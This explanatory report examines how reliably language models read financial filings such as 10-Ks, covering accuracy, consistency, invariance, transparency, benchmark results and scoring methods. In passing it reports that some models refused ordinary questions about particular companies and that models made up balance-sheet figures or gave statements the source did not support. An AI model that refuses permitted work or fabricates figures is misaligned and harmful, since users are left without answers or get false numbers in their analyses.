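# How Reliable, Consistent and Transparent Language Models Are When They Analyse Financial Disclosures

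## Financial disclosures and what a reliable reading requires

Financial disclosures are the reports that companies publish about their business, risks and results, mostly because securities law requires them to. In the United States the main one is the 10-K, the annual report that most public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Investors use it to value shares, banks use it to decide on loans, and auditors, regulators and academic researchers study it too. Many of these readers now use large language models for part of this work. These are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and produce an answer by predicting it piece by piece. A model can process a filing in seconds, but it is harder to say whether readers should trust its answer, partly because "reliable" covers several properties, and a model can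 have some of them without the others.

Users in 2026 range from private investors to the SEC. FINRA's *GenAI*, a review for 2026 by the body that oversees US brokerage firms, ranks summarising and extracting information as member firms' top use of generative AI. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes investors who put filings through ChatGPT, Claude or AlphaSense, a research platform with customers such as JP Morgan and Pfizer. Company accountants and auditors already use AI in financial reporting, according to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, and Cohn's *EY leverages AI for audit* (2026) reports that the audit firm EY has been expanding its own use. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI Strategy Governance and the Discipline of Principles* (2026), a law firm's note, describes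 SEC tools intended in part to speed up the review of disclosures. The best evidence on private investors comes from Ecker, Li and colleagues' *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analysed 1.7 million stock-related queries made on a large Chinese platform in the first half of 2024. None of these sources counts how many filings people read through a model. Chronicle.lu's *ALFI Survey Finds 97% Use Generative AI, Only 19% Advanced* (2026) covers a November survey of Luxembourg's fund industry, but its 97% figure is for generative AI use in general.

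### What a 10-K contains

SEC rules fix the order of topics in a 10-K, and *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains them item by item. Item 1 describes the business, including its main products, subsidiaries and markets, and often its competition. Item 1A lists the most significant risk factors, generally in order of importance. It focuses on the risks themselves, so readers may have to look elsewhere for what the company is doing about them.

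The place to look is often Item 7, management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), where managers explain the year's results in their own words. They cover cash and borrowing, known trends, changes from the year before, and the estimates that most affect the accounts. Item 8 contains the audited financial statements: the income statement, balance sheet, cash flow statement and statement of stockholders' equity. The notes after them give the details behind the totals, such as when each loan falls due. Item 15 lists the exhibits, which include the company's bylaws and copies of its material contracts.

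The company files a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three fiscal quarters. An SEC proposal would let companies report twice a year instead (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the filing, and an independent accountant audits the financial statements. The audit opinion does not cover management's narrative, and the SEC reviews filings without vouching for them. A model's answer can therefore match the filing exactly and still repeat the company's mistakes or optimism. Accuracy tests in this field nearly always compare an answer with the filing, so they do not check whether the filing itself is right.

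### Why filings are hard to read

Financial disclosures are hard to read reliably partly because they are long. Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, collected 4,999 corporate annual reports, including both glossy shareholder editions and 10-Ks, which averaged 138 pages. *FinGREAT* (2026) examined 1,300 10-Ks from 2000 to 2025 and found that the MD&A, a single item in the filing, had a median length of 57,400 characters, or about 9,000 words. 10-K files have also grown. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), the minimum size for a file in the largest third of each year's 10-Ks rose from 0.23 megabytes in 2000 to 3.2 megabytes in 2025. That fourteenfold rise overstates the growth in prose, since the files also contain formatting code and data tags. But the prose has grown too, and earlier accounting research cited by Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not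 Using*, traced much of that growth to sections heavy with boilerplate, where company-specific material is easy to miss.

The content is also scattered. Most companies leave pay and governance out of the 10-K and refer the reader to the proxy statement, a separate document for the shareholders' meeting that typically arrives a month or two later. A debt covenant (a condition that a borrower must keep to, such as a ceiling on debt relative to earnings) may get one sentence in the MD&A, while its full wording appears only in a loan contract among the exhibits. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* had to include 4,510 exhibits alongside 15,600 main documents to study covenants. According to *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (2026), older extraction software loses figures that sit in an unexpected section or a footnote, and the resulting gaps in structured datasets affect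 over 70% of firms. Those gaps are one reason researchers turn to language models.

A table may give amounts in thousands while the text beside it uses millions, and often only a line above the table states its scale. Confusing the two makes a figure wrong by a factor of 1,000. In tests by Moslonka and colleagues, a model with a systematic scaling error got 15.0% of individual figures right, compared with 91.4% for the best of the four models.

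Companies differ in how they label a figure and what they include in it. *LEDGER* records long-term debt at three different scopes, and cash both with and without restricted cash, which is money a company holds but cannot freely spend. A question about "debt" or "cash" that doesn't specify the scope can therefore have several defensible answers.

A year label such as "2025" can also cover different periods at different companies. Nvidia's fiscal year closes in late January, so Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had to match its "2025" filing with the 2024 filings of Apple, Microsoft and the other companies in the sample. Periods can also differ within one filing, since income statements in second- and third-quarter 10-Qs show three-month and year-to-date figures side by side.

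Some of the most prominent numbers follow no common standard. US companies prepare their statements under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but they may add their own measures, such as an "adjusted" profit that leaves out restructuring costs. They must show how each measure differs from the nearest GAAP figure, though two companies can still use the same name for measures they calculate differently. Moslonka and colleagues left out EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), one of the most quoted measures in finance, partly because its meaning depends on the reporting standard.

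### How a language model reads a filing

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. A figure such as 412,600 usually becomes several tokens. The average report in *LEDGER* contains 126,274 tokens.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including both the question and the answer. Windows now reach hundreds of thousands of tokens even in small models, so a whole annual report often fits, though it did not fit in every system in 2025. Mohsin tested five chat systems between August and October of that year and cut each company's business section to roughly 3,000–3,500 tokens to fit the smallest window among them, so the models had no access to any text past the cut.

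When a filing is too long, or processing all of it costs too much, a system can use retrieval. It divides the document into passages, scores each one against the question, and gives the model only the best matches. Some methods score by shared words, others by similarity of meaning. Moslonka and colleagues tested three methods on 10,000 questions about single figures. With the best method, the top five pages included on average 37% of the relevant pages. This percentage makes the results look worse than they are, because the relevant pages include those that mention the figure only in passing, and one good page may be enough. But if retrieval leaves out the passage with the answer, the model has to respond without seeing it.

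A model given a complete filing may still fail to reflect an important disclosure in its judgment. Liu and Liu took filing material from twelve US companies and inserted one serious, specific risk into each, such as a covenant threshold or a settlement payment. They asked a model for an investment judgment and compared it with the judgment it gave when neutral text of equal length replaced the risk. They then padded the filings with unrelated text, from 2,000 tokens up to 128,000. In the short version, the disclosure raised the model's probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect became indistinguishable from noise, and it remained so at greater lengths. Yet at 128,000 tokens the same model could still retrieve the disclosure for all twelve companies when asked directly. The sample was small and they wrote the disclosures themselves,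 but they found the same pattern when they removed real passages from twenty complete 10-Ks. With more capable models, the effect persisted in longer filings before fading.

The order of information in a disclosure may also affect a model's response. Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago runs a class exercise in which students reorder a disclosure, without rewriting it, to get more favourable responses from models. Bloomberg Government reports that some models are less likely to take account of the middle of a document.

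The model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws the next token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens.

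If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the most likely token's probability to 78%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 47%. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the most likely token instead. This removes random sampling, but small differences in computation can still change the output between runs, and the most likely token can still be wrong.

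### Four properties of an answer

An invented example helps distinguish the properties. Harrow Pumps closed its fiscal year on 31 January 2026. Its balance sheet, in thousands of dollars, shows long-term debt of 412,600, excluding the current portion (the part due within a year), and a current portion of 37,400. A note gives the total, 450,000, and two paragraphs later mentions an unused credit line that is also $450 million. An analyst asks for Harrow's total long-term debt at year end, including the current portion. The answer is $450.0 million.

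**Accuracy** is how often a model's answers match what the filing states or implies. An answer of $412.6 million is wrong, even though it comes from a real line in the right table and has the right units.

**Run-to-run consistency** is how often the same model gives the same answer to an identical input. A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, as when the analyst asks ten times and gets the same incorrect figure of $412.6 million each time. An analyst who reruns the question as a check will then become more confident in a false figure. The check is appealing because measuring consistency requires no answer key, whereas measuring accuracy requires someone to establish the right answer first.

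**Invariance** means that the answer stays the same when something that should not matter changes. For example, the analyst might reword the question to ask how much long-term debt Harrow had in total, counting what falls due within a year. The request is the same, so the answer should be too. A model that always answered $450.0 million to one wording and $412.6 million to the other would be consistent on each wording but not invariant. The test is valid only if the changes really are immaterial. If the new wording did not mention the current portion, $412.6 million would be a reasonable answer.

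**Transparency** is whether a reader can find out where an answer came from. Suppose a second model returns the correct figure, $450.0 million, with no explanation. The model may have added the two balance sheet lines or copied the total from the note. If it instead used the amount of the credit line, it is right by luck and will probably be wrong next year, when the two amounts differ. A page reference or a quotation would let the analyst check the figure in a minute, but it would not prove that the model used that passage. Researchers use the term faithfulness for whether a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Liu and Liu's experiment suggests that a model that can recite a covenant threshold may still give a verdict that the threshold did not affect.

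### Agreement beyond chance

Tests of consistency count how often two runs agree, and tests that rely on human labels count how often people agree with each other. The raw count flatters whenever one answer is much more common than the rest. Imagine two runs of a model that sort filings by whether the company breached a covenant, with each run answering "no" for about 89% of them. If both runs dealt out those labels at random, they would still agree on about 80% of the filings. Chance-corrected agreement takes that part out:

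(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 90% and the agreement expected by chance is 80%, the value is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5. The runs achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

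Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both follow this pattern and differ mainly in how they estimate the expected part. Kappa suits cases where several people sort items into categories. Mohsin chose alpha for ratings on a five-point scale because it can be calculated when some ratings are missing. The version used also counts 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

Correcting for chance agreement can matter a great deal. Moslonka and colleagues had three people judge whether software had copied each of 273 tables properly from the page. Pairs of graders agreed 91.3% of the time, barely more than the two invented runs, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.81. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was only about 54%, which left much more room for disagreement than in the invented runs. A percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer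 was. A high corrected value is not by itself evidence of accuracy, since two runs that mislabel the same filings in the same way score a perfect 1.

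## Finding, calculating and comparing figures

Questions with numerical answers are the easiest to mark, but reaching the number takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

Returning to the invented example of Harrow Pumps, suppose the analyst now asks for the company's long-term debt as a multiple of the year's operating income, whether that multiple rose or fell, and how it compares with that of a rival, Calder Valves. Harrow has $450 million of debt and $150 million of operating income, a multiple of 3.0. A year earlier it had $420 million of debt and $120 million of operating income, a multiple of 3.5. Calder has $640 million of debt and $200 million of operating income, a multiple of 3.2. Harrow's debt has therefore fallen relative to its operating income, and the multiple is slightly lower than Calder's.

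| Step | Typical error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the passage | Takes operating income from a table for one division ($110 million) | Multiple of 4.1 |
| Pick the period | Takes last year's operating income ($120 million) from the next column | Multiple of 3.75, which looks like a rise |
| Read the unit | Reads an income figure of 150,000, stated in thousands, as plain dollars | Multiple of 3,000 |
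| Apply the definition | Leaves out the debt due within a year | Multiple of 2.75 |
| Calculate | Divides the fall of 0.5 by this year's 3.0 instead of last year's 3.5 | A fall of 17% instead of 14% |
| Compare | Leaves out the debt due within a year for Calder only ($580 million remains) | Calder at 2.9, so Harrow looks more indebted |

Only the multiple of 3,000 is obviously absurd. The period error and the comparison error are more serious than they look because each reverses a conclusion.

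### Where real answers go wrong

Finding the right figures matters most in systems that use retrieval. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested twenty models on questions about annual reports. Software cut each report into overlapping pieces of 1,000 tokens and gave every model the same five pieces for a given question. When those pieces contained enough information, the models answered 77.9% of questions correctly on average. On the 575 questions where the pieces did not contain enough information, accuracy was 12.0%. Retrieval problems accounted for 48.9% of all failures, so a better search method might help a user more than a better model.

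A model can also find the right figures but attach them to the wrong years. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test built on SEC filings, describes a question about revenue by region where a model found both correct percentages, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped them, turning a decline into an increase. Fourth quarters cause a different problem because companies don't file a separate 10-Q for them. In one example from *Finance Agent v1.1*, by the AI testing company Vals AI, the model had to collect monthly figures from Netflix's 10-Ks and add them up to work out how share repurchases changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024.

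Indian reports often state amounts in crores, which makes units a particular difficulty. A crore is ten million, so anyone who reads crores as millions is off by a factor of ten, which is much easier to miss than a factor of 1,000. Twelve of the twenty models Spörer tested gave the right 2022 revenue for Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company. The twelve included several Chinese models but not Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Spörer suggests that Chinese models may have seen more Asian financial documents in training, but a single question is weak evidence for this.

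The answer can depend entirely on which definition is used. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* gives the example of whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay rebates to policyholders. Insurers owe a rebate when medical costs fall below a set share of premiums, either 80% or 85% depending on the type of plan. In 2020, Centene's medical costs were $86,264 million and its premium revenue was $100,055 million. That gives 86.2%, just above the higher threshold, so Centene seems to owe no rebates. But Centene also reports combined "premium and service revenues" of $103,800 million. Dividing by that figure gives 83.1%, so Centene seems to owe rebates on any plan with the 85% threshold.

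Arithmetic seems to be a smaller problem than it used to be, partly because models can now use calculators. Sonwalkar (2026), in *DeepFinance*, a test of work on company acquisitions and investments, found that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. *Fin-RATE* reports a similar failure. A model needed a company's current assets and current liabilities to calculate a ratio, but it failed to extract them from the balance sheet and made up values that reversed the trend.

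Models that compare companies may also mix them up. In another *Fin-RATE* example, a model credited Cadiz, whose cash position had deteriorated, with the other company's improvement. The model also used 2021 data in an analysis of 2020.

### Questions about one annual report

Spörer's Financial Touchstone test has 2,967 questions about 495 English-language annual reports from companies listed on stock markets in 22 countries. Most of the reports cover 2021 to 2023. The questions cover the same six topics for each company: revenue, revenue growth, cash flows, key financial measures, business segments and legal form. This range is narrow but includes both easy and hard questions. All twenty models gave Toyota's legal form correctly. Only two gave the right revenue growth for Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender whose report uses several fiscal-year conventions, and six gave figures with no support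 in the text.

With retrieval failures excluded, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model (88.4%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (86.7%). The next three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Kimi K2.6 (83.5%), GLM 5 (82.0%) and Mistral 3 (81.3%). All three scored higher than proprietary models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A bank that must keep documents on its own computers would therefore lose little accuracy by using a good open-weight model, at least on questions like these. The three open-weight DeepSeek models were less accurate, scoring only 75–76%.

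The ranking for false statements was quite different. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 0.08%, although it ranked only thirteenth for accuracy, with 76.6%. Kimi K2.6 was close behind at 0.13%, while Mistral 3 had a rate of 13.0% despite similar accuracy. Spörer counts a statement as false only if the source doesn't support it, so a real figure from the wrong year or row is an error but not a false statement. A model could therefore have a rate near zero and still make most of the mistakes in the table above.

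People who answered the same kind of questions for an earlier version of the test scored 82.8%, with false statements at 2.8%. Three models scored higher, but their scores leave out failures to find the right page, which the human score includes. When retrieval failed, the two Claude models answered about 12–13% of the questions correctly. Including those questions lowers Claude Opus 4.6's score to roughly 74%, well below the human score. However, the people worked without time pressure and were told to check every answer twice, so a busy analyst might do worse.

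Some Chinese models refused to answer certain questions. All three DeepSeek models refused five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions when Spörer reached it through its developer's own service, but answered all of them through an intermediary. Refusals made up only 0.08% of the recorded attempts by Chinese models, but they were concentrated in questions about a handful of companies, so an investor who follows one of those companies would encounter them much more often than average.

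### Questions across years and companies

Analysts rarely want one figure from one report. Jiang and colleagues built *Fin-RATE* to measure how well language models answer questions that span several reports. They collected 2,472 filings by 43 US-registered companies from 2020 to 2025, including 10-Ks, 10-Qs, proxy statements and reports of single events, and divided them into 15,311 passages. They then made 2,500 questions of each of three types. The first type requires a single passage. The second follows one company over several years and requires three passages on average, and the third compares companies and requires an average of 5.6. Many questions require calculations, but others concern risks, strategy or governance, so the scores don't measure numerical skill alone.

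Three language models marked each answer as correct, partial, incorrect or a failure (off-topic or empty). Only correct and complete answers count towards accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 had helped to write the questions, yet it scored 20.2% on those about a single passage, mainly because 1,574 of its 2,500 answers were partial.

In the detailed results of *Fin-RATE*, the average accuracy of 17 models was 28.8% on single passages, 14.4% across years and 10.1% across companies. The models therefore lost about half of their accuracy across years and nearly two thirds across companies. The abstract gives these falls as 18.60% across years and 14.35% across companies, but the figures are percentage points and seem to be in the wrong order, since the larger fall was across companies.

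| Accuracy with the right passages supplied | One passage | Several years | Several companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 28.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.3% | 28.9% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% | 9.7% | 3.3% |

The models in the average differed greatly. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, was the best on single passages but nearly useless for comparing companies. Some weaker models barely answered. DeepSeek-V3 gave off-topic or empty replies to 1,517 of the 2,500 company comparisons. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and an average that includes them is a poor guide to how a good model performs in late 2026.

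GPT-5 gave fully correct answers as often across years and companies as on single passages, but it gave fewer partial answers and more incorrect ones. The share of incorrect answers rose from 15% on single passages to 24% across years and 29% across companies, so the problem does not seem to disappear with better models. For an investor, an incorrect answer is worse than an incomplete one because it can put a wrong figure into a spreadsheet.

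In more than a third of the errors on questions covering several years, the model misunderstood the question, often by listing each year's position when asked for the trend. About 5% of these errors involved figures or events from the wrong period.

All of these scores come from tests where the models received the right passages. When Jiang and colleagues made the models rely on passages found by a search, using 500 questions of each type, GPT-5's scores were no longer stable. Its best results were 26.2% on single passages, 18.8% across years and 10.8% across companies. One reason is that different search methods suit different questions. For questions across years, matching words found evidence from the right years 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for matching by meaning. For comparisons between companies, matching by meaning did better, but it found evidence from more than one company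 only 23.8% of the time.

### Agents that look up the filings themselves

Newer systems can search again when the first passages they find don't help. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a calculator to decide what to do next. Tests of agents are closer to how analysts work because the model gets a question without a document.

The field has moved quickly from where it stood in 2023. That year Islam and colleagues published *FinanceBench*, one of the first tests to pose questions about complete company filings, and Spörer gives GPT-4's score on it as 19%. In 2025 The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the first version of Vals AI's Finance Agent, with 48.3%. The current version is considerably harder in its design. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, these were some of the scores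 on version 2.1 on 19 November 2026:

| Model | Rank | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 69.47% | $4.83 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 2 | 68.56% | $5.85 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 67.85% | $8.91 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 6 | 67.54% | $0.18 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 27 | 60.75% | $7.98 |

More expensive models score only slightly better here. Inkling 2 Small came within two points of the leader at about a twenty-seventh of the cost. The order of the top eight models means very little, because they all fall within 2.3 points of each other and the choice of questions alone could move a score by about two points either way, if version 2.1 kept the 450 test questions of its predecessor.

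The scores of 48.3% and 69.47% also can't be compared directly to measure progress, because Vals AI has changed the test several times. Moving from version 2 to version 2.1 raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by about nine points, from 58.59% to 67.85%. Scores within a single version are a better guide, and those on version 2 rose rapidly, from 42.98% for a February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 65.40% for Gemini 4 Argon, which led in October.

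Vals AI designed the version 2 questions to require the depth of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Each agent could search the SEC's database and the web, download pages, query them, look up share prices and use a calculator, and had two hours for each question. The best model in each category scored 81.8% on extracting and calculating reported figures and 84.8% on analysing earnings. The best scores were lower for comparing the valuations of similar companies (52.0%), which often requires adjustments for items in footnotes, and for building financial models (34.5%). As in *Fin-RATE*, models did worse when they had to combine figures from different places.

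The headline score is based on several checks for each question. Some are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers so important that an answer without them scores zero. An answer that gets these right but misses lesser points earns partial credit. Vals AI also reports the share of answers that pass every check. It gives the best result on version 2 as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another, so even the best agent got little more than half of the questions completely right.

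Results differ on other tests. Snorkel AI, a data company, tests agents on questions it created from 10-Ks. GPT-5 and o3 both score 81%, although they are much older than the models at the top of Vals AI's list. Scores are lower on Sonwalkar's *DeepFinance*, whose 21 tasks take a human professional an average of 27.1 hours each and come with a "data room", the collection of documents that a buyer examines before a deal. The best system, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, met 57.6% of the experts' criteria. The same model ranked only 31st on Finance Agent v2.1, possibly because Sonwalkar ran each model in its own agent software, whereas Vals AI gives them all the same tools.

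*DeepFinance* also found that models often find evidence that matters for a decision but don't act on it. Liu and Liu observed the same failure in their experiment. Errors can also accumulate in longer work such as memos, where later figures depend on earlier ones.

### Checking a document for contradictions

Models can also look for mistakes that are already in a filing. Kensho, an AI company owned by S&P Global, tested this with a dataset called FIND, described in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). Financial experts edited real documents so that one part contradicted another. For example, they might change an entry so that a table no longer added up, or point a reference to the wrong figure. The models then had to list every inconsistency they could find. The 500 documents have a median length of about 60 pages and include 10-Qs, bond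 disclosures, credit analyses, US labour statistics reports and non-fiction books.

GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. GPT-5.5, which came out after Kensho wrote its paper, found 76%. Models found fewer inconsistencies in longer documents. GPT-5.5 found 92% in the relatively short labour statistics reports, 84% in 10-Qs and 60% in bond disclosures. Models also did worse when the evidence came late in a document.

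Most interestingly, GPT-5 kept reporting inconsistencies that the experts had not planted, and when Kensho had experts check them, more than half turned out to be genuine errors in the original documents. On average, GPT-5 found about one such error per financial document. About a third of the extra reports were of no use, even counting those that flagged merely confusing passages as useful. That seems acceptable for a first check, given that a person takes about four hours to review just the tables in an annual report. But a person would still have to find the quarter of planted errors that even GPT-5.5 missed.

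Even if a model finds no contradictions in a document, the figures may still be wrong. If a company states the same wrong revenue figure on every page, the model has no contradiction to find.

### How marking affects the scores

Every accuracy score depends on an answer key, and both people and models make mistakes when they write one. By rechecking questions where a model's answer had been marked wrong, Spörer found and corrected 67 incomplete and 15 unsupported answers in Financial Touchstone, about 3% of the total. This method catches errors in the key when a model disagrees with it, but not when the models make the same mistake.

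At least one answer in the key still seems doubtful. Only two of the twenty models matched the key when naming Unilever's business segments for 2021. The key lists five areas where Unilever hoped to grow, such as skin care and plant-based foods, but the passages also contained its three formal reporting segments: Beauty & Personal Care, Foods & Refreshment, and Home Care. Spörer treats the models' answers as incomplete, but most accountants would probably give the three segments too.

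The Centene question has a similar weakness. Vals AI gave full marks to an answer that the company as a whole owed no rebate in either year. But the rule applies to individual plans, and the same answer includes the $294 million in rebates payable that Centene had recorded at the end of 2025. Whether Centene "had to pay a rebate" therefore depends on whether the question is about the whole company or its individual plans. Vals AI wants each question to have one unambiguous answer, which is evidently hard to achieve even with expert reviewers.

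Problems of this kind may limit scores. In 2026, Vals AI stopped adding new models to *CorpFin*, its test on long credit agreements, because performance had levelled off, with the best model at 73.19%. The remaining 27% could be questions that are too hard for current models or questions with faulty answer keys, and it's impossible to distinguish the two from the score alone.

Rounding can also affect a model's score. Centene's ratio rose by 5.71 percentage points between 2020 and 2025 if calculated from the exact values, and by 5.70 if each ratio is first rounded to two decimals. Either figure is accurate enough for almost any purpose, but a strict marker could reject one of them. Spörer's marking allows for rounding and differences in units, and accepts a list of key measures with 60% of the expected items, provided that it includes the headline ones. Vals AI tightened its tolerances in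 version 2, so some answers that used to pass now fail. A low score on a strict test matters less to an analyst who needs a rough growth rate than to someone preparing a regulatory filing.

A language model usually marks the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 marked most of the answers in Financial Touchstone, including its own, and it came first. That doesn't prove favouritism, but a different marker would have made the result more convincing. Vals AI uses a panel of three models from different companies, and *Fin-RATE* uses a similar one.

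Another difficulty is that developers may train new models on public test questions, deliberately or not. Spörer kept the questions and answers private until publication, and the steep drop in accuracy when retrieval failed suggests that the models had not memorised them. The models may still remember facts about well-known companies from other sources. Future scores on the dataset will deserve less trust now that it is public. Vals AI protects its 450 test questions by keeping them private, but outsiders therefore can't check the answer key for errors like the one involving Unilever.

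Finally, most of these scores rest on one attempt per question. The answer counts in Financial Touchstone and *Fin-RATE* are consistent with one answer per model for each question. Vals AI runs every model three times and reports the average, which makes the score steadier but doesn't show how consistent the model is. An average of 70% could come from a model that always gets the same 70% of questions right, or from one that gets each question right 70% of the time.

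## Scoring open-ended interpretations

Analysts also ask questions they can't settle with a figure, such as "What is the company's competitive position?" Suppose Harrow Pumps reports in its 10-K that it has the lowest production costs in its industry and that two customers provide 40% of its sales. One analyst might call its position strong because its costs are low, while another might call it fragile because it relies on two customers. Both have read the filing correctly, but they weigh the two facts differently, and they may also be thinking of different rivals or time spans.

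Some answers are still wrong. Stating that no customer provides more than 10% of Harrow's sales contradicts the filing, and never mentioning the two customers leaves out something most investors would want to know. A good scoring method has to catch such errors without penalising reasonable differences of opinion.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

The cheapest methods need a reference answer, which someone prepares in advance. Software then calculates how closely the model's answer resembles it.

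**ROUGE** measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The version Mohsin used divides the number of matches by the number of words or pairs in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. **Jaccard similarity** is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. All of these scores run from 0 to 1.

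Suppose the reference is "Harrow is taking market share from Calder." Two possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder is taking market share from Harrow. | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Customers are leaving Calder for Harrow. | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The first answer reverses the meaning of the reference but gets two perfect scores because it uses exactly the same words. The second is close to the reference in meaning but scores badly on every measure.

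**Cosine similarity** is meant to handle paraphrases. A model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the two lists, treated as arrows, their similarity is a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score can show that two differently worded sentences are related. But sentences about the same companies and the same market share tend to have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other, so a high score is better evidence that an answer is on topic than that it is right.

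These measures can also fail to separate good answers from bad ones. In *Extract, Match, and Score* (2025), a test on long financial answers, three models scored almost the same (0.84, 0.85 and 0.85) on BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word. When the researchers broke the answers into separate points and matched those, the precision scores were 0.38, 0.63 and 0.65. They preferred the second set because they expected larger models to do better. That expectation is plausible, but whether larger models do better is part of what the test is supposed to measure.

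### Ratings by people and by models

People can judge the meaning directly, usually by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance or clarity. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) treats manual grading by experts as the most reliable standard for such qualities, but describes them as largely subjective. Researchers therefore check whether different raters give similar scores, often with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance.

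Alpha can be low even when raters give similar scores. Suppose two raters score the same ten answers, and each gives nine 4s and one 5, but they give the 5 to different answers. They agree on 80% of the answers, yet alpha is −0.06, because chance would produce about as much agreement. The raters disagree about which answer is best, so their scores can't be used to pick it out.

Human ratings are also slow, so language models often do the marking, as they do in tests of figures. In *FinLFQA* (2025), GPT-4o receives the question, the answer, a reference answer and the financial reports, and gives up to five points each for accuracy, correct numbers and support from the evidence. Two people with finance backgrounds rated 50 of the answers as a check. A detailed marking scheme can bring a model's grades much closer to those of human experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between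 the two rose from 0.204 to 0.627 when the model had such a scheme. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rise and fall perfectly together.) Someone with no financial expertise wrote the instructions used without the scheme, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

### A pilot study with five raters

Mohsin's pilot study, published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, combined human ratings with all the text measures in the example above. It covered 21 business sections (Item 1) from 10-K filings, three each from Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla. Mohsin asked GPT-4, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini Pro, Perplexity and DeepSeek-V2 ten questions about each section, on topics such as strategic goals, competitive position and reliance on a single line of business. This produced 1,050 answers. Mohsin also asked for step-by-step reasoning in separate runs,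 but this reasoning was not scored.

Five people rated the answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria. These are the averages across the five raters, calculated from the scores that Mohsin published for each of them:

| | GPT-4 | Perplexity | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.11 | 3.94 | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.65 |
| Completeness | 4.12 | 4.11 | 4.18 | 3.93 | 3.84 |
| Clarity | 4.17 | 4.07 | 4.12 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
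| Conciseness | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.35 | 3.92 | 4.30 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.99 | 3.93 | 4.21 | 4.10 | 3.83 |
| **Overall** | 4.08 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 3.99 | 3.92 |

GPT-4 came first overall, but its lead depends on giving conciseness the same weight as factual accuracy. Without conciseness, Gemini wins by 4.18 to 4.10. Mohsin names Claude as the best system for factual accuracy, although Gemini's ratings are higher.

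Agreement between the raters was very low. Mohsin calculated alpha for each system on each criterion, and the 25 values ran from −0.071 to 0.125, with five below zero. A common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is about 0.67, so the ratings can't show which of a system's answers were better. Agreement may have been low partly because most ratings were close to 4, as in the example with two raters.

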